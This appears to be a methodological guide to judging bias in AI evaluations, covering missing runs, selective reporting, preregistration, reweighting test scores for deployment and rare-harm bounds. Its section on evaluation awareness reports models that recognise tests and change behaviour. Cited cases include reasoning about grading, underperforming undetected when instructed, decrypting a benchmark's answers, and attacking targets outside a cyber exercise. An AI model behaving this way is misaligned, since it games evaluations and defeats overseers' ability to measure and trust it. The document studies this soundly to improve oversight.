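*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark of whether coding agents follow a project's rules, is a good example of full reporting. Its designers ran four models on 500 tasks under four conditions, and 61 of the 8,000 runs (0.8%) ended without a verdict on whether the code worked. In most of these, the agent had submitted an empty patch, run for an hour, got stuck in a loop or left stray files in its patch. The rest were host errors or environments that would not start, even after retries. The designers counted all 61 as failures. Even if all of them came from one model, this choice could have lowered its score over 2,000 runs by only about 3 percentage points.

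Retries can also introduce bias. If a system has a 60% chance of passing each task and the evaluators give every failed task a second run, the pass rate rises to 60% + 0.4 × 60% = 84%. Retrying after a host error is fine, as long as the evaluators identify such errors without looking at whether the run passed.

Excluding data can be sound if researchers set the rule in advance. Awuni and colleagues left a fifth model family, Falcon, out of their main analysis because 88.5% of its verdicts were ties. They had set their exclusion criteria before calculating any preference scores, and they also report results with Falcon included.

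The risk of bias from missing runs is low if the bounds are close together, or if the causes are clearly unrelated to the tasks. It is high if evaluators dropped timeouts or crashes that probably happened on hard tasks, and if the conclusion does not hold at the lower bound. The rating is "unclear" if a report gives only a percentage without the number of runs.

### Selective reporting

Choosing the best of several results inflates the score even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose a team tries five prompts, each with a true pass rate of 60%, and scores each one on its own 500 items. The scores will vary around 60% with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 2.2 percentage points. The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard errors above the mean, so the team should expect its best prompt to score about 60% + 1.16 × 2.2 ≈ 62.5%.

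The winning prompt scored highest mostly by luck, which will not carry over to users. If the team scores it again on 500 fresh items, it should expect 60%. Unlike a grader's errors, this bias shrinks as the test grows, and with 5,000 items per prompt it would be 0.8 points. It is also usually smaller if all five prompts are tested on the same items, because some of the luck then affects all five scores alike.

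*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that scores models by people's votes, let some developers test several versions privately and publish only the one they liked best. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its release of Llama 4 in 2025. To see how much choosing the best version could help a developer, the researchers secretly entered the same model twice. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, a difference that chance could easily produce, but four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The researchers ran these experiments through Cohere, a developer that competes on the same leaderboard, though this doesn't change the scores.

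Developers can also report results from a different version of a model for each benchmark, so every score may be accurate even though no single version achieved them all. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" in this way.

It is harder to tell how common such practices are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated capabilities on nine recent benchmarks that leading developers had publicised and on ten that they hadn't. Models did slightly better on the publicised ones, by the equivalent of two or three months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large. This is some evidence against severe distortion, but the test is weak because it used only 19 benchmarks. Many of the scores also came from outside evaluators, so the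 comparison provides little evidence of how developers choose among their own runs.

Dropped benchmarks are easier to spot, because an assessor can compare a developer's previous report with the new one. A developer may drop a benchmark because every model now passes it, or because it is broken, as OpenAI argued about SWE-bench Verified. But if a developer ran 12 tests and published only the eight that improved, the average improvement in the report will be too large. The assessor should ask for the missing scores as well as the reason for leaving them out.

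### Preregistration and who did the evaluating

The best protection against selective reporting is preregistration, in which evaluators deposit a dated plan before they see any results, somewhere they cannot alter it. For an AI evaluation, the plan should specify the model version, items, prompts, number of attempts, grader, exclusion rules and main result.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a strict use of preregistration in a study of p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. The researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, then registered their datasets, settings, exclusion rules and thresholds on 25 March 2026. They applied this plan to six models released afterwards. Nobody could have chosen the plan to suit those models, because they did not exist when it was registered. The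 researchers treated only the first of the six as the confirmatory test and the other five as exploratory.

A developer tests its own model throughout development, so it can't arrange this, but it can register the final evaluation before running it. OpenAI has preregistered forecasts of how its models would behave in use. For chemical and biological risks, the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) requires a model report to state what results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, the report must also say whether the developer registered that interpretation publicly or with a credible third party. A developer that has registered that passing the easy tests would be a cause for concern can less easily call the model safe because it failed the difficult ones.

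An evaluation plan can allow corrections, so evaluators don't have to foresee every problem or publish a score they know to be wrong. If they find a broken grader halfway through, they can fix it, explain why and report both scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) acknowledges practical difficulties but still recommends that developers publicly register an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk than expected.

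Preregistration appears to be rare. The records that Reuel and colleagues compiled contained no link to a preregistered plan for any benchmark, though this may partly reflect how they collected the data. When only one party had reported a result, that party was often an outsider. Results that only the developer had reported were most common for agent benchmarks, at 15.1%, and rare for safety benchmarks, at 0.8%. When both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, the developers supplied none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders supplied 16.6% of them on average.

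An outside evaluator has less reason to choose a flattering number, but may still depend on the developer for money or access. OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, this arrangement stayed secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model with a high score on the benchmark. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. A risk-of-bias report would cover any effects of this tie under contamination and selective reporting.

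The signalling questions are:

1. Did the evaluators fix the set-up, grader, exclusion rules and main result before seeing any scores?
2. Do they report every set-up, model version and benchmark they tried?
3. If they chose the best of several, did they score it again on fresh items?
4. Do they explain the absence of any benchmark that they used to report?

The risk of bias from selective reporting is low if the published result follows a preregistered plan, or if the evaluators report everything they tried. It is high if they chose the best of many runs or versions and present its score as typical. Most reports will meet neither description because they omit the number of set-ups the team tried. Their rating is "unclear", as *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* advises whenever the relevant information is missing.

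## Judging whether the model behaved differently because it was tested

An evaluation with fair items, a suitable set-up and an accurate grader can still give the wrong misbehaviour rate if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. Similarly, a patient in a drug trial who knows that a nurse will count the leftover pills may take them more regularly than patients outside the trial do. Medical researchers call such changes the Hawthorne effect, after studies of factory workers in the 1920s and 1930s.

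AI evaluations differ from clinical trials in ways that limit the comparison. Patients know they are in a trial because they agreed to join it, but a model has to infer whether it is being tested and can be wrong in either direction. A single misbehaviour rate also lacks the comparison group that protects a trial against bias. However, unlike trial investigators, evaluators can give a model the same task twice, once with signs of a test and once without, and the model will remember nothing of the first run.

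### Recognition, statements and behaviour

An assessor should ask separately whether the model can tell that it is in a test, whether it says so, and whether its behaviour changes. Only a change in behaviour biases the result. Suppose the model believes it is in a test in a share a of test runs and a share b of real uses. Its misbehaviour rate is m₁ when it believes this and m₀ when it doesn't. If nothing else differs between the test and real use, then

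test rate − real rate = (a − b) × (m₁ − m₀).

Suppose a model believes it is being tested in 50% of test runs and 5% of real uses, and misbehaves 1% of the time when it believes this and 4% of the time when it doesn't. Its misbehaviour rate is then 2.5% in the test and 3.85% in real use, so the test understates misbehaviour by 1.35 percentage points. If the model misbehaves at the same rate whether or not it believes it is being tested, the result is unbiased even if the model recognises every test.

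Models often recognise tests without behaving differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% depending on whether they seemed to be under observation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

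### What each measure can miss

The simplest measure is to show a classifier, often the same model in a fresh conversation, a transcript and ask whether the transcript came from a test or from real use. This shows whether the model can tell the difference when asked, but it doesn't show that the model considered the question while doing the task.

Evaluators can also have a monitor search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. Such remarks are good evidence that the thought arose, but a model can recognise a test without writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model stated its awareness in 1.1% of conversational turns, while its internal activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) suggested awareness in 6.8%. Only 0.3% of turns showed both, so the model stated its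 awareness in about one in seven of the turns with clear signs of it. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in all six open-weight models, with an AUROC above 0.7. Given one prompt of each kind, such a probe would rank them correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe can detect awareness that the model never states. But it may have learned to recognise formatting instead, and it can't show that the model uses the information. Outside evaluators usually can't run a probe on a commercial model.

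Anthropic has a tool that turns a model's activations into short English descriptions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a simulated conversation with a user who had become dependent on the model. Nobody in the conversation mentioned grading, but one of the tool's descriptions was "reward-model scoring example". The model behaved well. In other transcripts, the descriptions suggested that the model thought the environment was fake, and it took an unauthorised action anyway. Unspoken awareness of being tested can therefore accompany good or bad conduct, so an assessor can't infer the direction of a bias from awareness alone.

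### Awareness in tests and in real traffic

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, is OpenAI's study and the most informative comparison so far. It measured GPT-5.2's test awareness in real ChatGPT conversations, in traditional tests and in simulated traffic, where the model writes a new response to a real conversation. The study used a classifier and two monitors of the model's written reasoning. One monitor flagged statements that the model was in a test of its alignment, and the other flagged "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about oversight or grading.

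| Source | Classified as a test | Stated awareness of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The classifier identified nearly every traditional test, usually from obvious features such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Its mistakes on real traffic mostly involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. A high detection rate means little by itself. In the AIME row, the classifier recognised almost every problem as a test, but the model rarely reasoned about grading while solving one.

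The 26.80% for scheming tests is also an average over 15 very different datasets. One large dataset about sabotaging safety evaluations reached 43.68%, while eight others had no stated awareness. An assessor should therefore look for the rate on the test that produced the result.

Williams and colleagues also had monitors rate how much this reasoning influenced the model's decisions. On a scale from 0 to 100, metagaming averaged 50.5 in scheming tests and 72.7 in reward-hacking tests, against 0.08 in real traffic. The monitors based these ratings on the model's reasoning, though, and a model may give a reason that had no effect on what it did.

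### Whether behaviour changes

To find out whether awareness changes behaviour, researchers have to change the cues that suggest a test and keep everything else the same. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* with 371 role-playing prompts. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write seven versions of each prompt that sounded more natural, then used a probe on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to pick the version that looked most like real use. Six models then answered the original and rewritten prompts, and other models labelled each answer as honest, deceptive or a refusal.

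Rewriting raised the share of prompts that the probe classed as deployment-like from 14.8% to 26.4%. Random changes to the sentences left it at 15.1%. Across the six models, deceptive answers fell by an average of about 25 percentage points, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13. The number of deceptive answers fell from 205 to 97 for Claude Opus 4.1 but barely changed for the smallest model, GPT-OSS 20B.

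Xiong and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores are "optimistic upper bounds" on good behaviour, but the models deceived more on the test-like prompts, which suggests the opposite. The experiment also changed more than how closely the prompts resembled a test. One original prompt told the model to play an employee who had missed a deadline and wanted to avoid blame, and then had the manager ask what happened. In the rewritten version, a user who had missed a deadline asked the model what to tell the manager. Claude played the lying employee in the first case and advised honesty in the second. A model whose behaviour does not depend on whether it is being tested could give both responses. A better control would change role-play into a request for advice but keep the test-like format. The probe also still classified almost three quarters of the rewritten prompts as test-like.

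Adding a sentence to an otherwise identical prompt is a cleaner experiment. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, found that bias fell greatly in almost all the models tested when they were told that the prompt was part of an evaluation "designed to test your behavior". In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a similar sentence to a coding task with a planted shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1 went only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, but the difference for Fable 5.2 is large. If Fable 5.2 sometimes recognised the test without the sentence, the 34% could underestimate how often it takes the shortcut when it doesn't think it is being tested.

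In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models at OpenAI working as agents on long tasks in which they met a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six behaved well more often in comparable real situations than in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed success rates substantially. A false objective moved them in the opposite direction from the correct one.

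This may partly explain why the added sentences had such different effects. The sentences in the other two experiments mentioned a test of behaviour, which hints at the objective. The models and tasks also differed. So if an evaluator only adds "this is a test" and sees no change, the model's guess about what the test measures may still affect its behaviour.

Evaluators with access to a model's activations can also weaken its internal representation of being in a test. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card, quotes Anthropic's finding that doing so modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour. In June 2026 Anthropic likewise reported only modest effects on Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour, though that model's outputs expressed awareness of being tested much more often than those of earlier models.

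Awareness can also distort capability scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases where the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers, which inflates the score. For dangerous capabilities, the concern is that a model might recognise the test and deliberately do badly. Anthropic had a grader check 800 Mythos 5.1 transcripts for this, and none scored above 1 out of 10. This is only moderately reassuring, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when instructed to underperform, could do so without its monitors detecting it.

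### Results for current models

Developers now publish how often most major models show awareness of being tested, but they seldom measure how that awareness affects behaviour. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-6 Astra stated such awareness in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the lower of these settings. Because of Astra's high rates and a test period of only three days, Apollo declined to treat the model's low misbehaviour rates as substantial evidence about its alignment.

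The UK's AI Security Institute had the opposite problem, because Astra misbehaved in its tests. In 60 of 499 simulated cybersecurity challenges whose instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra went after targets outside the exercise. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, the test exaggerates the danger. But the institute points out that other developers' models have wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting outside the permitted limits. A model that wrongly believes it is being tested can therefore cause harm in deployment.

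According to the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a judge model found internal signs of evaluation awareness that it could connect to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much behaviour changed, or in which direction. The objection is fair because a judge can link awareness to a choice without knowing what the model would otherwise have done, and the choice may have been to behave better or worse.

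### Whether realistic prompts are enough

The figures for GPT-5.2 suggest that realistic prompts can almost remove the difference in awareness between tests and real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) concludes that models don't seem able to distinguish simulated conversations from real ones. But GPT-5.2's case was about the easiest to make realistic, because the model was responding to conversations it had already taken part in and didn't have to use a simulated computer system for long.

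Tests of agents are harder to disguise. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with a model simulating the tools, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tasks. The rate in the original traffic, which came from several models, was 0.76%. Astra seems to have recognized the simulation more often, although it might also have been more likely to mention it.

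OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested could explain Astra's better behaviour. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol overall, and about 57% fewer on tasks where neither model stated any such awareness. Stated awareness is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but the check can't rule out unstated awareness.

More natural wording may become less effective as models improve. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) found that smaller models recognise tests by their format, while larger ones often reason about the situation. The models studied were all small by current standards, so the trend may not continue in the same way. Still, improving a prompt's format can't help if the situation is implausible, such as a new employee finding the company's master password in an open file. Awareness can also increase quickly.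 *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

Realistic prompts are worth using, but evaluators need to measure test awareness again for every new model. In the long run, it may matter more that a model behaves the same whether or not it recognises the test. Evaluators can check this with paired prompts, even if no test remains convincing.

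### Signalling questions and judgement

As in the other bias domains, "yes" points to a lower risk:

1. Did the evaluators measure awareness on this test, and by more than the model's written statements?
2. Is awareness about as common on the test as in real use?
3. Did they run the same tasks with and without signs of a test, including hints about its objective?
4. Does the conclusion hold after allowing for any change in behaviour?

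The risk is low if such an experiment shows that any change is too small to affect the conclusion, or if several measures detect about as much awareness in the test as in real traffic. It is high if the experiment shows a change large enough to overturn the conclusion, in either direction.

Often awareness is high and nobody has measured its effect. For a low misbehaviour rate, the assessor can then calculate how bad the error could be if awareness only ever suppresses misbehaviour. In the worst case, the model never misbehaves when it recognises the test, so all the misbehaviour comes from the other runs. If recognition doesn't depend on how tempting the task is, the real rate is then at most

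test rate / (1 − a).

If a test finds misbehaviour in 0.5% of runs and the model recognises half of all runs as a test, the real rate is at most about 1%, apart from sampling error. If it recognises 95% of runs, the limit is 10%. The limit is the observed rate divided by the share of runs the model did not recognise as a test. When a test finds no misbehaviour, this formula gives zero, but only the unrecognised runs count as evidence, so if the model recognised 900 of 1,000 runs, the result rests on the other 100.

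The assessor should choose "some concerns" if the conclusion holds at this limit and "unclear" if it doesn't. The value of a must include unspoken awareness, so a rate based only on written reasoning can make the limit far too low. If the evaluators measured only written reasoning, or measured nothing, the rating is also "unclear", and the assessor should ask them to run the paired experiment. Until they do, readers should follow Apollo in not taking a low misbehaviour rate as evidence that the model behaves well in use.

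## Calculating a deployment estimate from test results

After judging the seven bias domains, an assessor knows how far to trust a score as a measure of performance on the test set. The target claim is about deployment, where the mix of requests is usually different, so the assessor still has to convert the score. Statisticians call this conversion transport, and they worked out its rules mainly for clinical trials, whose volunteers often differ from the patients doctors later treat.

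Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age, one can estimate its average effect in New York by averaging the Los Angeles effects for each age group, weighted by New York's age distribution.

For an AI evaluation, kinds of case take the place of age groups:

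deployment rate = Σₖ (rate within kind k × share of kind k in deployment)

Suppose evaluators have sorted the tasks for a coding assistant into three levels of difficulty.

| Kind of task | Pass rate | Share of test | Adds to test score | Share of deployment | Adds to deployment estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 50% | 45 points | 20% | 18 points |
| Medium | 60% | 30% | 18 points | 30% | 18 points |
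| Hard | 20% | 20% | 4 points | 50% | 10 points |
| Total | | 100% | 67% | 100% | 46% |

The assistant scores 67% on the test, but its estimated score in deployment is 46%. This calculation is called reweighting, and an evaluator can also do it item by item, counting each hard task 50/20 = 2.5 times, each medium task once and each easy task 0.4 times.

The choice of weights matters. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, reweighted the items of four benchmarks. Scores changed by as much as 10%, and one model moved five places in a ranking of 14. The weights were random or based on which items models tended to pass or fail together, not on real use. The study shows how much results can depend on weighting items equally, but it doesn't predict performance in any particular deployment.

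### What the formula assumes

The estimate of 46% is right only if four assumptions hold, apart from sampling error.

The estimate assumes that the assistant passes each kind of task as often in deployment as in the test. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) describes the equivalent assumption for trials as strong and untestable. It is untestable because the analyst has no outcomes from the target population. Once an AI system is deployed, its operators can check the assumption against real traffic.

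The test must also include every kind of case that occurs in deployment, a condition called overlap. If a fifth of the real tasks involve a programming language that the test left out, the formula has no pass rate for them.

Testing and deployment must involve the same system, including its tools and safeguards, and the same outcome. For example, reweighting the rate at which code passes automatic checks can't give the rate at which maintainers would accept it.

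*A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) lists four ways in which a study can differ from its target: the people, the setting, the treatment and the outcome. Most of the statistical methods it reviews correct only for differences in the people and assume that the other three match. In an AI evaluation, reweighting therefore corrects for differences in the mix of tasks and users, but the assessor has to check the system, environment and outcome by other means.

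Dahabreh and colleagues also assume there is no Hawthorne effect, so reweighting can't correct the error if a model behaves better because it recognises a test.

The assumption of equal rates can fail badly, as it did for some older language software. Marshall, Thayaparan and colleagues (2021), in *Switching Contexts*, tested programs that find the names of people, places and organisations in text. Two of them, both trained on news reports, scored 88.8 and 88.1 out of 100 on other news reports, but 47.1 and 26.3 on Twitter posts. An evaluator who treated all text as one kind of case would have expected the two programs to perform about equally on Twitter.

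### Which differences reweighting can repair

Pearl and Bareinboim draw diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects, and they add a marker wherever two populations may differ. For a test score, the idea comes down to two paths:

> **Reweighting works:** move from test to deployment → different mix of cases → different pass rate
>
> **Reweighting fails:** move from test to deployment → different pass rate for cases of the same kind

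Leaving out an arrow is a substantive assumption. An assessor who omits the direct arrow from deployment to the pass rate assumes that the new setting doesn't make tasks of a given kind easier or harder. The table applies this to the furniture shop's assistant.

| Difference between test and use | What it affects | What the assessor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged goods come up more often in real chats | Mix of cases | Reweight |
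| Real refund disputes are more tangled than test disputes | Rate within a kind | Divide the kind further, or try a range of rates |
| The test contains no chats in Polish | Overlap | Test some, or calculate bounds |
| The shop's version can't see delivery records | System | Rerun the test with the shop's set-up |
| The vendor counted every closed chat as resolved | Outcome | Grade the saved chats again |

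Writing down such assumptions invites criticism, whereas listing threats looks prudent. Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". But readers can't tell from a list of threats when a result does carry over, so an assessor should also state what would have to be true for the estimate to hold.

Reweighting for the wrong reason can be worse than doing nothing. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, using a model that predicts which customers of a music-streaming service will cancel. They estimated the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. In one scenario, where users had actually become less active, reweighting the old data gave an average error of 0.01, compared with 0.12 when they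 assumed that nothing had changed.

In another scenario, a database fault recorded zero activity for a random half of the users. The data again showed less activity, but the users' behavior had not changed. Reweighting counted the affected users as people who had lost interest, and its error was 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change.

Leest and colleagues recommend reproducing the fault on old data with known outcomes, then reweighting only on variables that the fault did not affect. In experiments with simulated faults, this generally improved the estimates. The main experiments assumed that engineers had already identified the fault, though identifying it is often the difficult part.

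The shop could face the same problem. Suppose test chats without an order number mostly come from confused customers with complicated problems. In deployment, many more chats might lack the number because the shop's web form deletes it. Reweighting would treat these chats as if they came from confused customers. The shop would do better to delete the numbers from ordinary test chats and rerun the assistant on them.

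### Choosing the kinds of case

An assessor could divide cases by difficulty, topic, language, length or other characteristics. A division affects the estimate only if the pass rate differs between the kinds of case and their shares differ between test and deployment. If the shop's assistant does equally well in English and Polish, for example, the share of Polish chats can't affect the estimate. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, call a characteristic that is associated with larger or smaller errors a "prediction error modifier".

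The kinds should also reflect what makes cases easy or hard, because using a convenient stand-in may give a wrong estimate. In an example from Pearl and Bareinboim, the Los Angeles researchers record language proficiency instead of age. Proficiency doesn't influence the treatment's effect and is only a sign of age. If New Yorkers are the same age as people in Los Angeles but learn languages earlier, the unadjusted Los Angeles result is correct for New York, and reweighting by proficiency would introduce an error.

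Request length can mislead in the same way. Benchmark designers may write long descriptions for hard tasks, while real users write long messages because they paste in whole email threads. An assessor who reweights by length would then underestimate the deployment success rate. Difficulty is a better basis for reweighting if raters apply the same rules to test items and real requests, without seeing whether the model passed.

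Dividing cases by several characteristics at once can leave too few items of each kind. Three levels of difficulty, two languages and five topics make 30 kinds, and a test of 500 items will have few or none of some of them. Analysts can instead train a classifier to distinguish test items from real requests, using equal numbers of each. If it gives an item a 75% chance of being a real request, similar cases are about three times as common in deployment as in the test, so the item gets a weight of three.

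Dahabreh and colleagues compare this method with one that predicts the outcome for each member of the target population and averages the predictions. They also describe "doubly robust" methods, which combine the two and give the right answer in large samples if either the weights or the predictions are right. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) extends the approach to studies in which people rate a model's output. It corrects for raters who differ from the intended users and for raters who drop out, if the recorded characteristics account for both. All of these methods still require equal rates within each kind and overlap.

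### What reweighting costs in precision

A reweighted estimate is usually less precise than the original score because it relies heavily on kinds of cases that were rare in the test. If the coding test had 500 tasks, the 67% score would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. The 46% estimate would have a wider margin of about 4.6 points (41% to 51%) because half of its weight falls on only 100 hard tasks. If the test had contained just ten hard tasks, they alone would have contributed a margin of about 12 points.

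If evaluators know the deployment mix in advance, they can choose test items to match it. With the same total number of items, split into 100 easy, 150 medium and 250 hard, the margin would be about 3.6 points.

Sometimes there are enough test items but too few reliable grades, because only an expert can judge the responses. In *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) have experts grade a random subset and collect easily obtained signals, such as a model grader's scores, for every item. Suppose experts grade the responses to 50 of 500 hard tasks and pass 20% of them. The model grader's average score is 30% on those 50 tasks but 26% on all 500, which suggests that the experts happened to get slightly easier tasks. If a one-point difference in the model grader's average corresponds to a half-point difference in the true pass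 rate, the corrected pass rate is 20% − 0.5 × (30% − 26%) = 18%.

The cheap scores don't have to be accurate, because the method uses only the difference between two averages of the same scores. A grader that scores every item ten points too high gives the same correction as one without that error. Across eight benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues report efficiency gains of 2.7 to 11 times in estimating the rates within each kind. They also derive a version that weights these rates by the deployment mix, but don't test it in their experiments. Either version makes the estimated rates for test items more precise, but can't show whether those rates hold in deployment.

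### When the rates may differ in use

Nobody can confirm from test data alone that the assistant will pass each kind of task at the same rate in use as in testing, so the assessor should work out how much the estimate depends on this assumption. If the assistant passes 10% of the hard tasks in use instead of 20%, the estimate falls from 46% to 18 + 18 + 5 = 41%.

Working backwards from the decision often helps. Suppose a company will use the assistant only if it completes at least 40% of tasks. Easy and medium tasks contribute 36 percentage points, so the assistant has to pass at least 8% of the hard ones. The company's engineers may find it much easier to judge whether 8% is plausible than to estimate the exact pass rate on hard tasks.

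The error may affect every kind of task at once. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh, 2023) proposes a method with a single adjustable number. For yes-or-no outcomes, this number multiplies the odds of the outcome (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) in every group. For the coding assistant, halving the odds of a pass gives rates of 82%, 43% and 11% for the three kinds of task, and an overall estimate of 35%. Doubling the odds gives an overall estimate of 58%.

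The data can't show which factor is right, so the three statisticians choose a range of factors by asking which overall rates of the outcome are plausible in the target population. If people who know the company's work would not believe an overall success rate below 35%, the assessor can leave out factors below one half. This is a judgement, and the report should name the people who made it and give their reasons.

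For methods that work directly from the text of the items, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, provide a limit on the error from whatever the analysis leaves out. This may be something outside the text, such as who wrote it, or something in the text that the software fails to capture. The limit is

error ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

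The analyst can calculate σ and ν from the data. σ is the typical size of the errors in predicting the model's results, and ν grows as the weights become more uneven. The analyst has to supply the other three values. C_Y represents how much the missing factors would help to predict results, C_D represents how much they would change the weights, and ρ represents how closely these two effects are related. A missing factor therefore doesn't bias the estimate if it has no effect on results, or if it is equally common in the test and in deployment.

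Lin and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems that had probably been in the model's training data, and on two sets of altered problems. One set changed surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the logic needed to solve the problem. An ordinary doubly robust adjustment overestimated the model's performance on both altered sets, but by less on the one with surface changes.

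The original problems and those with changed logic also overlapped almost perfectly when measured with most of the simpler language models used for the adjustment. A check that only compares the wording of test items with that of real requests can therefore miss an important difference.

The researchers already knew the model's true performance, and they increased the assumed strength of the missing factors until the limit included it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an analyst would have chosen the right strength beforehand. To choose it, they suggest hiding a factor that the analysis does capture, seeing how much difference that makes, and assuming that the missing factors are about as important.

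### Kinds of case that nobody tested

Suppose 15% of real requests are of a kind that the test left out, such as tasks that require reading a diagram, and the assistant passes an estimated 46% of the other 85%. Those passes make up 0.85 × 46% ≈ 39% of all requests. As with missing runs, the overall pass rate has a lower bound of 39%, if the assistant fails every request of the untested kind, and an upper bound of 39% + 15% = 54%, if it passes them all.

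An assessor can narrow the bounds with outside knowledge. If similar assistants pass between 20% and 60% of tasks with diagrams, the estimate is between 42% and 48%. Doubts about the measured pass rates for the tested kinds of task widen the bounds. If the true rate for hard tasks is 10%, the original lower bound falls from 39% to 35%.

*Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (Lu and Basu, 2024) uses similar reasoning for trials. Lu and Basu divide the target population into people the trial excluded, people who resemble very few participants, and people the trial represents well. They estimate the treatment's effect for the well-represented group in the usual way and try a range of assumed effects for the other two. The overall estimate is the average of the three groups' effects, weighted by group size.

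Excluded people need separate treatment because the trial contains no evidence about them. It contains some evidence about people who resemble very few participants, but so little that a handful of results can dominate the estimate. Similarly, an assessor shouldn't let two hard tasks in Polish represent a tenth of a shop's traffic, even if the formula allows it.

Analysts often leave out the poorly covered cases instead. This is acceptable if they state the narrower claim, for example that the assistant should complete 46% of requests that resemble the test, which make up 85% of all requests. Lu and Basu point out that the result for the people who remain may differ from the result for the original target population. A buyer who cares about all requests therefore still needs the bounds.

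### Rare harms

A test can find no harmful responses even when the true rate is above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent, representative prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,000 prompts, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. If none of the 1,000 responses is harmful, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is therefore about 0.3%. A rate that high would mean about 30,000 harmful responses in ten million conversations.

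The limit is approximately 3/n, so evaluators would need about 300,000 representative prompts with no harmful responses to rule out a rate above one in 100,000. This assumes the grader catches every harmful response. If it catches only a fifth of them, the limit for 1,000 prompts with no detected harm rises to about 1.5%, or 150,000 cases in ten million conversations.

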